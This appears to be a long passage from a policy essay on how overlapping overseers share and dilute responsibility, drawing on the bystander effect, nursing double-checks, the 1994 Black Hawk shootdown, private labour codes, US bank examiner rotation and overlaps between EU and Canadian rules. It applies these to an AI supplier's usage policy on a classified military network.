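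The effect also depends on whether people think the others can help. *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports that five-year-olds helped an adult less often when other potential helpers were present. When a barrier kept the others from helping, the children did not help less often.

This matters for the Claude deployment because Anthropic could not read the department's prompts. A reviewer who knew only that the contract included a usage policy might have assumed that Anthropic was enforcing it, while one who knew that Anthropic couldn't see the prompts would have had no reason to leave a breach to the company. Telling each overseer what the others cannot see could therefore reduce diffusion of responsibility with almost no effort.

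Giving one person responsibility seems to help as well. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) staged a choking fit during a group task. Participants assigned as leaders were quite likely to intervene, while those in subordinate roles generally did not. The leaders were in charge only of the task and had no special duty to deal with emergencies.

### A second nurse

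Professionals who check one another's work are a closer match for AI oversight. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but he had no evidence of how carefully each one had looked. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them, so they have at least tried to measure the effect.

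*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an early comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. The second nurse reduced errors by about 29%, or roughly one per 1,160 medications. If the second nurse had caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3 per 1,000. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small gain mattered clinically.

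Other hospital studies are less informative. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check medicines that two had previously checked. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the hospital could have missed a large change in either direction.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (2025) cites a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is not effective, but that conclusion is too strong. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* more accurately reports insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, and notes that most studies did not establish whether nurses had checked independently. In that paper's own intensive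 care data, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose.

Even if second checks achieve little, diffusion of responsibility may not be the reason. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) describes checks ranging from independent to "primed", in which the second nurse knows what answer to expect. In a primed check, the same mistake can mislead both nurses even if they are trying hard. Nurses also skip the second check because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads, can't find an available colleague or see little need for it.

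### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reviewed the military's investigations in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). The fighters were searching a no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before other planes entered it. The crew of an AWACS, a radar and control plane, was responsible for identifying unknown aircraft and knew that the Black Hawks were in the area.

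The F-15 pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had found unknown aircraft, but none of the crew told them about the Black Hawks. The pilots also tried and failed to identify the helicopters electronically. Each then made a single pass, but his speed, height and distance made it unlikely that he would see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot then shot down one helicopter and told the wingman to shoot down the other.

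The record suggests that the lead pilot may have thought the wingman had confirmed the identification, but it does not support the same conclusion about the wingman. The accident board thought the lead pilot had reasonably understood the wingman's reply to mean that he had also seen two Hinds. The wingman said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He also said the lead pilot had already overridden the request to confirm. The military judge who examined the charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied. If so, the lead pilot had already relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself, and the wingman then fired relying on the lead pilot's identification.

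The AWACS crew is a clearer example of people who could have acted and did not. Several officers had the symbols for the friendly helicopters on their screens. One of them, the Airborne Command Element, had authority to stop the fighters. The pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to him and did not, but the accident board gave this little weight because he already knew about the intercept. He later told investigators that he had done nothing when the pilots called out two Hinds. The officer in charge of the controllers told investigators that "no one is responsible" for tracking the helicopters.

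That answer suggests a gap as well as diffusion, since the crew believed that controlling Army helicopters was not their job. Another cause was that the helicopters were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the fighters. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots had discipline problems at the time and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, which may have made these two pilots hurry. An official who worked on the case counted more than 130 mistakes.

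Commanders responded by sharing more information and assigning responsibility more clearly. They put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and spelled out the AWACS crew's duties. No study could separate the effects of these changes, because the commanders made them all at about the same time.

### Who takes the blame

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible, and blame can be divided among so many people that no one's share justifies a penalty. Thompson argued for judging officials individually, by what they contributed and what they could have known, rather than blaming only the person at the top or blaming everyone equally.

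The inquiries into the Black Hawk shootdown ran into this problem. One officer advised against homicide charges for the AWACS crew because the pilots' mistake had come between the crew's failures and the deaths. The judge in the wingman's case recommended dropping the charges because the lead pilot had probably taken over the identification. The lead pilot, who in the board's view had reasonably relied on the wingman, faced no charges. Investigators considered 14 officers, and the only one who went to court-martial was acquitted. However, the Air Force's chief of staff later barred both pilots from flying, and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft, for at least three years.

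The same could happen on the classified network. Suppose a model mistakes a clinic for a barracks and a strike follows. The supplier could not see the prompts. The integrator decided how the software displays possible targets, the department's testers had tried the system on other examples, and an analyst passed the model's suggestion to the officer who approved the strike. An inquiry might find each of them slightly at fault without finding that anyone committed an offence.

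If overseers expect that result, they also have less reason to act beforehand, because part of what they gain from stopping a breach is avoiding blame for it. In the volunteer's dilemma, halving U raises K/U from 0.25 to 0.5 and the chance that none of five overseers acts from 18% to 42%.

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

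In the clinic example, the officer who approved the strike is the most likely crumple zone. The campaign against Iran had roughly 340 targets a day. If ten officers had shared them and each worked ten hours a day (both staffing figures are invented), they would have had about 18 minutes per target. Even a careful officer could struggle to find a hidden error in that time. An inquiry could consider only the officer's approval and never examine why the software had ranked a clinic as a target.

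A partial civilian example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Uber disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber's system relied on the human operator to step in when avoiding a crash required hard braking, and the operator was looking at her phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight of such tests. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

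Uber left out a safeguard partly because a person was there to act instead, which is close to responsibility diffusion. But both safeguards were Uber's, so the crash does not show that a regulator or supplier held back because another regime existed. The public record on Claude doesn't show that either. It shows who could see the prompts and who tested the model, but not how carefully anyone looked or what they expected the others to catch.

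## Whether private rules support public law or replace it

A factory that assembles computers for a foreign brand usually answers to both state labour inspectors, who enforce national law, and the brand's auditors, who enforce a code of conduct that the factory accepted to win the business. An AI supplier's usage policy is likewise a private rule that covers some of the same conduct as public law, but researchers know much more about the factories.

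A private code can replace public enforcement without doing harm. Workers are better off if auditors catch violations that an understaffed inspectorate would have missed. The harm comes when officials cut inspections or legislators drop a bill because the code seems to have dealt with the problem. Locke, Rissing and Pal (2013), in *Complements or Substitutes?*, use "substitute" for the harmless case, in which private auditing tackles problems that a weak state leaves alone. They call private auditing a complement when it runs alongside active public enforcement.

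### Private standards meet local law

Bartley (2011), in *Transnational Governance as the Layering of Rules*, argues that private standards add a layer to existing law. Nearly every country already has laws on wages, unions and land, even if it enforces them badly, so Bartley considers the regulatory void that supporters of private standards often describe mostly imaginary. A private standard may simply require compliance with national law, require much the same practices as the law does, or require something different.

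Bartley interviewed 71 people from companies, unions, campaign groups and certifiers in Indonesia between 2008 and 2010 to see how the layers meet in practice. He found them mostly through referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of how the rules interacted than of how often they did.

In Indonesian forestry, the private standard conflicted with national law. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body that sets standards for well-managed forests, requires that communities with legal or customary rights keep control over logging on their land unless they freely agree to give it up. Indonesian customary law, *adat*, supported this requirement because it treats land as a community's collective property. But under President Suharto the state had claimed almost all forest land, and the Forestry Act of 1999 reaffirmed its control. The forestry ministry routinely granted logging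 concessions with little regard for communities' claims.

A company could therefore hold a valid concession and still fail the FSC's audit. Auditors looked for "free and prior informed consent", but companies often got their concessions before anyone consulted the community. The FSC also required clear legal tenure, but by some estimates the state had never properly defined about 90% of its forest land. Some people in the industry asked why a company should answer for the government's neglect of land rights.

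Indonesia had the world's third-largest area of tropical forest but only about as much FSC-certified land as Bolivia or Lithuania. Bartley considers conflict over land one of several reasons for this. The FSC standard gave communities another way to press their land claims, and certifiers found them hard to ignore. But it did not change who owned the forest, and a company that could do without a certificate could keep logging under its concession.

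In the Indonesian factories, law and private codes largely agreed. The Trade Union Act of 2000 guaranteed freedom of association and set strong penalties for employers who obstructed unions, and most brands' codes endorsed the same freedom. Some unions used the codes as leverage in bargaining, but the agreement between the written rules helped less than one might expect.

At PT Panarub, a shoe factory near Jakarta that supplied Adidas, workers formed a new union in 1998 because they thought the existing one was too close to management. The new union's organisers faced harassment and dismissal. After a monitoring group reported on the case in 2004, Adidas pressed managers to declare their support for freedom of association. But the two unions could not agree on how to verify their membership, and Adidas declined to intervene. Indonesia's new system for settling labour disputes might have decided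 the matter, but it was not yet operating. The new union survived but lost many of its members and its chance to bargain for the workforce.

At PT Kasrie, a towel factory in East Java, private auditors awarded a certificate for decent working conditions even though, according to a campaign group, managers had fired union organisers. The body behind the certificate investigated and accepted that the audit was faulty, but it let the certificate stand. Its reason was that the union, which the managers had broken, no longer existed, so there was no current violation to correct.

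Bartley calls this "complementarity without reinforcement". Both layers contained the right rule, but the private bodies were unwilling or unable to settle disputes and the state's courts were not ready to. Other cases turned out better. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet) describes research on two Central American garment factories where campaigners, brands, and officials from both the buying and the producing countries all helped workers to organise. *Reinforcing the State* (Amengual and Chirot, 2017), also using evidence from Indonesia, argues that international programmes can reinforce state regulation when they make state institutions more relevant. A brand could do that by requiring its factories to take union disputes to the state's labour court, once the court is working.

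### Combinations that help, clash or depend on order

In the 1998 book *Smart Regulation*, Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky tried to work out which policy instruments work well together. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridged version of the book's last chapter, Gunningham and Sinclair distinguish combinations in which the instruments always complement each other, those in which they always work against each other, and those whose effect depends on the circumstances. They also argue that regulators should sometimes use instruments in sequence, starting with the mildest.

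In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme as an example of complementary instruments. The agency encouraged firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals voluntarily while keeping its existing limits in force. Volunteers went beyond the legal minimum, and firms that stayed out still had to meet it. The two instruments complement each other only if the voluntary target is stricter than the law, because a voluntary scheme set at the same level at best duplicates the law.

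Pollution taxes and detailed technical rules clash. A tax works by letting each firm find its own cheapest way to pollute less. Suppose a firm could avoid a tonne of pollution for $20 by changing its fuel, but a regulator orders it to install a filter that costs $50 per tonne. The firm pays $30 more for the same result, and the tax no longer influences its choice of method. (The figures are invented.)

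Their example of a sequence comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. INPO relied on education, peer pressure and increasingly stern letters, but some operators ignored them all. After five years of frustration, INPO turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. INPO was better placed to apply the early pressure, but only the commission could impose the final penalty, so the two had to communicate.

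Gunningham and Sinclair warn against gradual escalation where a mistake could cause catastrophic or irreversible damage, or where the regulator has only one chance to influence the party it regulates. In those cases the first response has to be strong.

### A public enforcer behind the private code

INPO is a single, unusually successful case. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested how much public enforcement matters, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which facilities improved their compliance after committing to regulate themselves.

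Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because a firm that expects frequent inspections has a lasting reason to comply, whereas one that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Facilities with poor records had the most room to improve but were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

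Regulators chose which facilities to watch, and firms chose whether to commit, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between the firms. But the pattern agrees with the INPO case, and the data cover a decade.

Locke and colleagues could compare how the same private code worked under different public enforcers. Hewlett-Packard (HP) gave them its audits of 276 supplier factories from 2003 to 2009, all based on essentially the same electronics industry code. Only seven factories met every requirement at their last audit. Results varied widely by region and subject.

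| Region | Factories | Full compliance on labour | Full compliance on health and safety | Full compliance on environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 66 | 52% | 30% | 39% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 25 | 88% | 20% | 48% |
| Greater China | 149 | 5% | 3% | 9% |
| Latin America | 36 | 25% | 31% | 39% |

Under the same code, 88% of factories in one region complied fully on labour, compared with 5% in another, so the code alone cannot explain how factories behave. Stronger states do not fully explain the difference either, because Central and Eastern Europe led on labour but did worse than Latin America on health and safety.

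For a closer comparison, Locke and colleagues visited the Czech and Mexican plants of two HP contract manufacturers, which they called Alpha and Beta. Both manufacturers relied heavily on agency workers, who often got worse pay or fewer benefits than permanent staff.

Czech law had entitled agency workers to comparable pay since 2005, and the state enforced its labour laws. Inspectors made 12,845 visits in 2008 and fined 2,196 organisations, up from 810 two years earlier. In 2007, HP's auditors found that Alpha's Czech plant was paying agency workers the ordinary hourly rate for overtime, without the 25% premium the law required. After Alpha corrected this, agency workers still earned 70 crowns an hour for overtime while permanent staff earned 75, and HP kept checking until the rates matched. HP's auditors had detected the breach, and the law gave authority to HP's demand that Alpha fix it.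 Locke and colleagues class this as a case of private rules complementing public law.

In Mexico the labour law was older and the state rarely enforced it. Alpha's staffing agencies repeatedly fired and rehired workers on 15-day contracts so that they would not build up benefits. CEREAL, a local labour rights group, exposed the practice, and HP made Alpha stop it. Locke and colleagues credit this to the Accord, a private arrangement among CEREAL, the local factories and buyers such as HP. Under the Accord, CEREAL took workers' complaints directly to a factory's personnel manager. By 2007 it had handled 237 cases. The parties settled 78% of them by talking, and 47 ended in lawsuits. CEREAL's staff said the Accord settled complaints in one to three months, compared with one to three years in court.

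The Accord replaced only part of what a state does, though Locke and colleagues call it a substitute for the state. Mexican law still determined what compensation a worker should get. Workers also had to register their complaints with the courts within two months or lose the right to sue, and an employer who refused to settle could end up in court. The Accord might have been less successful without a statute to cite.

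In both countries, violations involving agency workers fell to zero by the last audits. However, HP's own staff counted the violations, and there were no similar factories without the code for comparison. The researchers interviewed managers and campaigners but not assembly workers, because they could not protect the workers from punishment for talking.

The line between complement and substitute is also unclear. Locke and colleagues class HP's environmental work in Mexico as a complement because national law supported HP's demands, even though the country's environmental regulator had little capacity to inspect. National law also supported HP's demands on agency work. The two cases differed in how much the researchers thought the state was doing.

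### What each inspector can see

HP's first audit of Alpha in Mexico did not uncover the 15-day contracts. The auditors may have missed them because the industry code had no section on agency workers. CEREAL discovered the contracts a year later by interviewing workers. HP's purchasing power made Alpha listen, and neither organization could easily have ended the practice alone.

Something similar happened in the Dominican Republic without anyone planning it. In *Complementary Labor Regulation*, Amengual (2010) studied state labour inspectors and private auditors who worked in the same sectors without coordinating. He argues that each had advantages the other lacked, which could lead them to complement each other. Bartley summarises the finding as showing that they filled different niches and so extended the reach of labour standards.

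Inspectors could find many more violations by dividing the work. Suppose a factory has 100 violations, half in its payroll and half on the shop floor, and each inspector has time to examine only one area thoroughly. Two inspectors who both examine the payroll will find 50 violations. If one of them goes to the shop floor instead, they will find all 100. A coordinator could tell them to split up, but they might do so anyway if one is better at reading accounts and the other at spotting dangerous machines.

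The Dominican state was also a capable partner. Schrank (2009), in *Professionalization and Probity in a Patrimonial State*, describes a system in which skilled inspectors use their judgment to balance worker protection against the needs of the economy. He found that Dominican officials responded to foreign pressure over labour rights by strengthening their commitment to this system. Two auditors with the same checklist and no access to workers would be less likely to help each other or to prompt the state to do more.

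### Codes as an argument against stricter law

Critics of private codes suspect that companies adopt them to limit their legal liability and keep governments and unions out. HP's record is mixed, since it wrote the electronics industry's first supplier code but had a history of avoiding unions in its own facilities.

In a later review, *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, Bartley points out that a company can supply private rules while working to block stricter public ones. He treats providing rules and inhibiting them as separate roles. An observer can therefore infer little from a good code about what the company is asking legislators to do, and would have to look at its lobbying as well.

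Evidence that codes hold back legislation is harder to find, because it would require knowing which laws a country would have passed without the codes. Bartley wrote in 2011 that there had been more speculation than research on how public and private rules influence each other over long periods. The HP audits cannot show this influence, because they cover six years and measure what happened in factories, not legislation. Mexico was enforcing its labour law poorly, but nothing in the study suggests that HP's code was the cause.

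### An AI supplier as enforcer

None of these studies examined AI, so applying them to a classified network is inference. The most obvious difference is that HP was a customer policing the factories that supplied it, while an AI supplier that enforces a usage policy has to police its own customer. HP had power over Alpha's Mexican plant, which worked only for HP and so had good reason to meet its demands, even though Alpha as a whole had many other clients and was strategically important to HP.

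When that customer is the Pentagon, it is also part of the government that enforces the law. INPO could report a stubborn operator to a commission with power over the plant. A supplier that suspected the Pentagon of a breach could go to court or to Congress, but would need evidence to persuade either.

The supplier is unlikely to have any, because only the department's staff and possibly the integrator can see the prompts. The supplier and the department do hold different information, and a similar division helped in Mexico and might have helped in the Dominican Republic. The supplier knows more about how its model was trained and where it tends to fail, and the department knows what its analysts ask the model to do. But HP's auditors could enter the factory and CEREAL could talk to its workers, whereas a supplier that cannot see into the network cannot connect what it knows to what users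 are doing.

The government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score. A reviewer with a security clearance could tell the supplier how many prompts scored above some threshold each month without revealing their contents. The department would have to agree to this, and the count would miss any misuse that the scoring system didn't recognise.

Even a supplier that knew of a breach might not be able to afford to withhold its next model, since doing so could end the contract and put other government business at risk. In the volunteer's dilemma, this makes K high. U is low if the department can get a similar model elsewhere, as it did for Maven, because any misuse could then continue with another company's product. Similarly, a logging company that lost its FSC certificate could still use its state concession.

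Anthropic risked its defence business over its contract restrictions, so the prospect of losing business does not always stop a supplier from defending its terms. But that dispute was about the wording of a contract, which Anthropic could read. Anthropic would find it much harder to contest a hidden breach of an agreed contract.

A usage policy could also weaken the case for legislation, although this effect is undocumented. A senator who believes that suppliers already prohibit a dangerous use may see less need for a statute against it. If no statute passes and the department then switches to a supplier with looser terms, neither the original policy nor a statute will prohibit the use.

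A usage policy is more likely to work outside classified settings. A company that runs a model for a bank on its own servers can log prompts where its contract and privacy law allow, and can close the account if it finds abuse. The bank also answers to independent supervisors. These conditions are closer to those in the Czech factories, where a private auditor could see the payroll and an active inspectorate enforced the law.

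On the classified network, a supplier can probably contribute most before delivery. An unlawful strike is irreversible, so a series of warning letters would come too late. A supplier could instead tell the department's testers which tasks its model performs badly. It could do this without seeing any prompts or threatening its customer, though the testers would still have to run their own tests to find faults the supplier missed.

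## What several supervisors do to strictness, consistency and cost

Private auditors and public inspectors have different powers and often different rules, so a difference in their results is hard to trace to any one cause. American banking allows a cleaner comparison, because two public supervisors apply the same rules to the same bank and a fixed schedule determines which one examines it next.

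### Examiners who take turns

A bank in the United States can get its licence, or charter, from the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, which is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. In the past, a bank could face a state and a federal examination in the same year. To reduce that burden, the Riegle Act of 1994 allowed federal supervisors to accept state examinations in place of their own. State and federal examiners then alternated, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

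Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The name stands for the rating's six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and count against it when it applies to merge or open branches.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare state and federal examiners between 1996 and 2010. Simply comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be lenient. Under the rotation, a schedule determines who examines a bank, regardless of its finances. If the same bank repeatedly gets worse ratings from federal examiners than from state examiners, changes in its condition are unlikely to be the reason, because its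 finances would have to worsen and recover in step with the schedule.

The comparison mostly covers sound and fairly small banks, because only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination rotate, and the largest ones do not.

| State-chartered banks | Federal examiners' share of downgrades | Federal examiners' share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
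| Non-members, under the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The pooled shares give a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, while the ratio for Federal Reserve member banks is 2.7 to 1. Federal examiners also issued 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest for management quality, probably the component that depends most on an examiner's judgement.

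State examiners partly reversed the downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened at federal visits and improved at state visits. After a first federal visit, the share of banks downgraded exceeded the share upgraded by about 7 percentage points. At the state visit that followed, the share upgraded was larger by about 5 points. Some of this reversal may reflect real improvement, since a bank that fixes the problem behind a federal downgrade is next examined by the state. But that would not explain why so many of the downgrades came at federal visits.

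### What followed for the banks

Under federal examiners, banks held more capital relative to their assets, reported more overdue loans and made lower profits. Each extra quarter of federal oversight shifted these measures by only about 3% to 5% of their within-bank standard deviation. Lending did not grow more slowly. The rise in overdue loans probably means that banks reported bad loans sooner, since borrowers had no reason to miss more payments when federal examiners were in charge.

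Some banks also began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If banks prepare more carefully for the stricter examiner, the ratings understate the true difference in strictness.

In states with a wider gap between federal and state ratings, more banks failed, banks had repaid less of the bailout money they received during the financial crisis, and the assets of troubled banks sold at steeper discounts. A bank whose past ratings gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank".

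This is weaker evidence than the rotation itself. A problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so examiners' ratings supply both the predictor and the outcome, although the analysis adjusts for each bank's average past rating. Bank failures are a more independent measure, but that comparison is between states, which differ in many other ways. Agarwal and colleagues think state leniency probably delayed repairs, but they acknowledge that a causal reading would need further assumptions.

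The study's main explanation for the leniency is that state supervisors care more about the local economy. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap in strictness was about 50% wider. State supervisors were therefore most lenient when their banks were most likely to be in trouble. States that spent more of their budgets on training examiners were closer to the federal standard. The study found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired, because fewer examiners from the lenient states moved into financial firms.

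### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state officials, criticized an earlier draft of the study in a letter to the researchers, arguing that they had misunderstood how supervision works (CSBS, 2012). According to the letter, state and federal examiners share their findings and take part in many of the same examinations. In a joint examination they decide the rating together, so it makes little sense to attribute it to the lead agency. Supervisors can also change a rating between examinations, and did so often during the financial crisis.

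CSBS also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. It argued that state examiners know local conditions and can balance a federal supervisor who applies a national view to a region where it does not fit.

The argument about coordination weakens the study less than it first appears to. If the agencies settle ratings together, the ratings should look similar whoever leads, so coordination would tend to hide a difference in strictness. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger non-member banks, which state and FDIC examiners usually visit jointly. The argument about correctness is stronger, because the rotation shows only that the examiners differ. The evidence on failures and later distress suggests which of them was right, but it is less certain.

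The draft said that banks had captured their state supervisors, a claim the letter called insulting and unsupported. The 2013 version reports no support for it.

### What overlapping agencies cost firms

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured what it costs American companies when several federal agencies oversee the same issue. They used the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, in which agencies publish their rules, proposals and notices. An algorithm sorted its text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, according to which words tend to appear together. For each topic and year, the researchers then worked out what share of the words each agency had written:

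fragmentation = 1 − the sum of the squared shares

If one agency writes 95% of the words on a topic and another writes 5%, fragmentation is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or 0.095. If each writes half, it is 0.5. In a 2022 draft of *Regulatory Fragmentation*, nuclear materials and aviation safety inspection were among the least fragmented topics, at 0.34 to 0.38. Freedom of information and government purchasing from small businesses scored about 0.95.

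A company's exposure is the average fragmentation of all the topics, weighted by how much of its annual report each topic takes up. A company whose report dealt equally with a topic at 0.35 and another at 0.95 would score 0.65. The researchers followed 60,573 company-years and asked whether a company did worse after its exposure rose, compared with others in its industry in the same year. The draft gives these results for a rise of one standard deviation:

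| Outcome in the following year | Change |
|---|---|
| Overheads relative to assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down about 5% of a standard deviation |
| Newly listed competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Competitors leaving the company's line of business | 8.6% more |

The effect on overheads is about one percentage point of assets, or $1 million a year for a company with $100 million in assets. The published article also reports that small firms in particular became more likely to leave their industries. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over more sales.

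The data suggest that companies did not gain from having several regulators, either by following the most lenient one or by lobbying whichever agency was easiest to influence. Companies with more exposure to multiple regulators spent less on lobbying, perhaps because it was less clear whom to lobby. That could make agencies harder to capture, a public benefit that would not appear in company accounts.

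The evidence on cause is weaker than in the bank study because no fixed schedule determined which agencies covered which topics. Several agencies might, for example, take an interest in an industry because its companies are already in trouble. The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by dropping companies whose operations had changed sharply, and by matching companies to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the result was not due to chance.

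The researchers also tried to separate repetition from inconsistency. Two agencies repeat each other if both make a factory report the same pollution figures on different forms. They are inconsistent if one requires metric units and the other imperial. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other, so the researchers looked at companies that dealt mostly with topics covered by joint documents. In the draft, the effect of fragmentation on those companies' overheads was 0.432, compared with an average of 0.545.

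Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that inconsistency matters more than repetition. A company can often reuse a report it has already written, but conflicting requirements may force it to run two systems and leave it unsure which agency to satisfy. However, the figures for overheads are inconclusive. The effect on overheads is only about a fifth smaller for companies that deal mostly with topics agencies write about jointly, so most of it remains even where agencies cooperate. Inconsistency may still explain some of the remaining effect, because agencies write some documents on those topics separately.

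All of these results measure costs to firms and leave out the harm that regulation prevents. If two agencies add $1 million to a company's overheads and prevent $10 million of pollution, the study counts only the $1 million. It therefore cannot show whether a fragmented system protects the public better or worse than a single agency would.

### When one regulator's monitoring becomes another's evidence

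A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan has several regulators too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules that apply to such a bank in the EU: data protection law, the AI Act, EU laws on investment services and consumer credit, equality law, and national financial regulation. The paper argues that monitoring required under one set of rules can produce evidence of a breach under the others.

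Suppose a bank operates in London and Frankfurt and uses the same credit-scoring model in both cities. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the bank to monitor the model, and the monitoring shows that it rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with similar finances. The FCA can ask why the bank treated those applicants unfairly, and a data protection authority can ask whether it processed their data fairly. Under the AI Act, the bank must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and the monitoring results are such a reason.

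The record lets each regulator show that the bank knew about the bias, instead of having to argue that it should have known. One regulator's order therefore reinforces the others, as long as the bank actually monitors the model.

The bank also has a reason to look less closely for bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that each regulator will fine the bank €2 million if it proves the bias, and has a 10% chance of proving it without the monitoring record and a 60% chance with it. With one regulator, monitoring raises the bank's expected fines from €0.2 million to €1.2 million. With three, it raises them from €0.6 million to €3.6 million, which is three times the increase.

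Reed and colleagues present this as a legal argument, not an observation of what companies do. The incentive weakens if the bank can correct the bias before it harms many people, or if regulators punish a failure to monitor more heavily than a problem that is honestly reported. The UK's data protection regulator already says that companies that report their own breaches can expect it to take that into account.

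### Europe's overlaps and Canada's

Graux, Garstka and colleagues wrote *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study published on 30 October 2025, for the European Parliament. They concluded that the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws are each well targeted on their own but together create significant complexity.

A public body that deploys certain kinds of AI must assess both the effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and the risks to personal data under the GDPR, according to CADE's *EU AI Act faces complexity test*. On cybersecurity, the AI Act overlaps with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, and with NIS2, which covers the security of networks and essential services. According to the study, these overlaps will probably lead to duplicated work and conflicting interpretations, especially for smaller companies without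 large compliance teams.

It recommended that, in the short term, regulators issue joint guidance and recognise one another's assessments. Legislators could then make targeted changes to remove duplicate duties, and perhaps eventually consolidate the digital laws.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a second study for the Parliament, separated the proposals that only cut paperwork from those that changed the substance of the rules. An amendment in June 2026 then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 (Etemad, 2026, in *SCITUS*), but the Act's transparency duties still took effect in August 2026.

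Postponing a duty leaves its overlaps with other laws unresolved. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the postponement means the bank in the example does not yet have to suspend its model under that Act. Data protection and financial rules still apply. The bank has less paperwork for now, but its customers have one less layer of protection, and the overlaps will return in December 2027 unless regulators or legislators resolve them first.

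Etemad focuses mainly on Canada, where there seem to be fewer conflicts. He extracted 127 requirements from the AI and privacy rules of the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. He found 23 that several jurisdictions share, such as telling people that an organisation is using AI, and only two potential conflicts.

In both of these conflicts, an organisation can comply with the federal and provincial rules at the same time. It can have outside experts review high-impact systems, as federal rules call for, and also maintain the internal governance that Ontario emphasises. Quebec's rules cover every automated decision that uses personal information, even one that federal rules would treat as low-impact, so an organisation can follow the stricter rule.

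Conflicts between AI rules are probably rare in Canada for now. A proposed federal AI law died in January 2025. The federal AI directive applies to federal institutions, Ontario's law to the public sector and Quebec's to private companies, so few organisations have to obey all of them. The AI provisions of Ontario's law still lack detailed regulations, and British Columbia has only policy and guidance. More conflicts could appear as these rules become more specific.

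The counts are also rough. Etemad counts 47 federal requirements, but the totals for his seven categories add up to 57. His company also develops the compliance framework that the mapping supports, so he has a commercial interest in showing that one set of controls can satisfy everyone.

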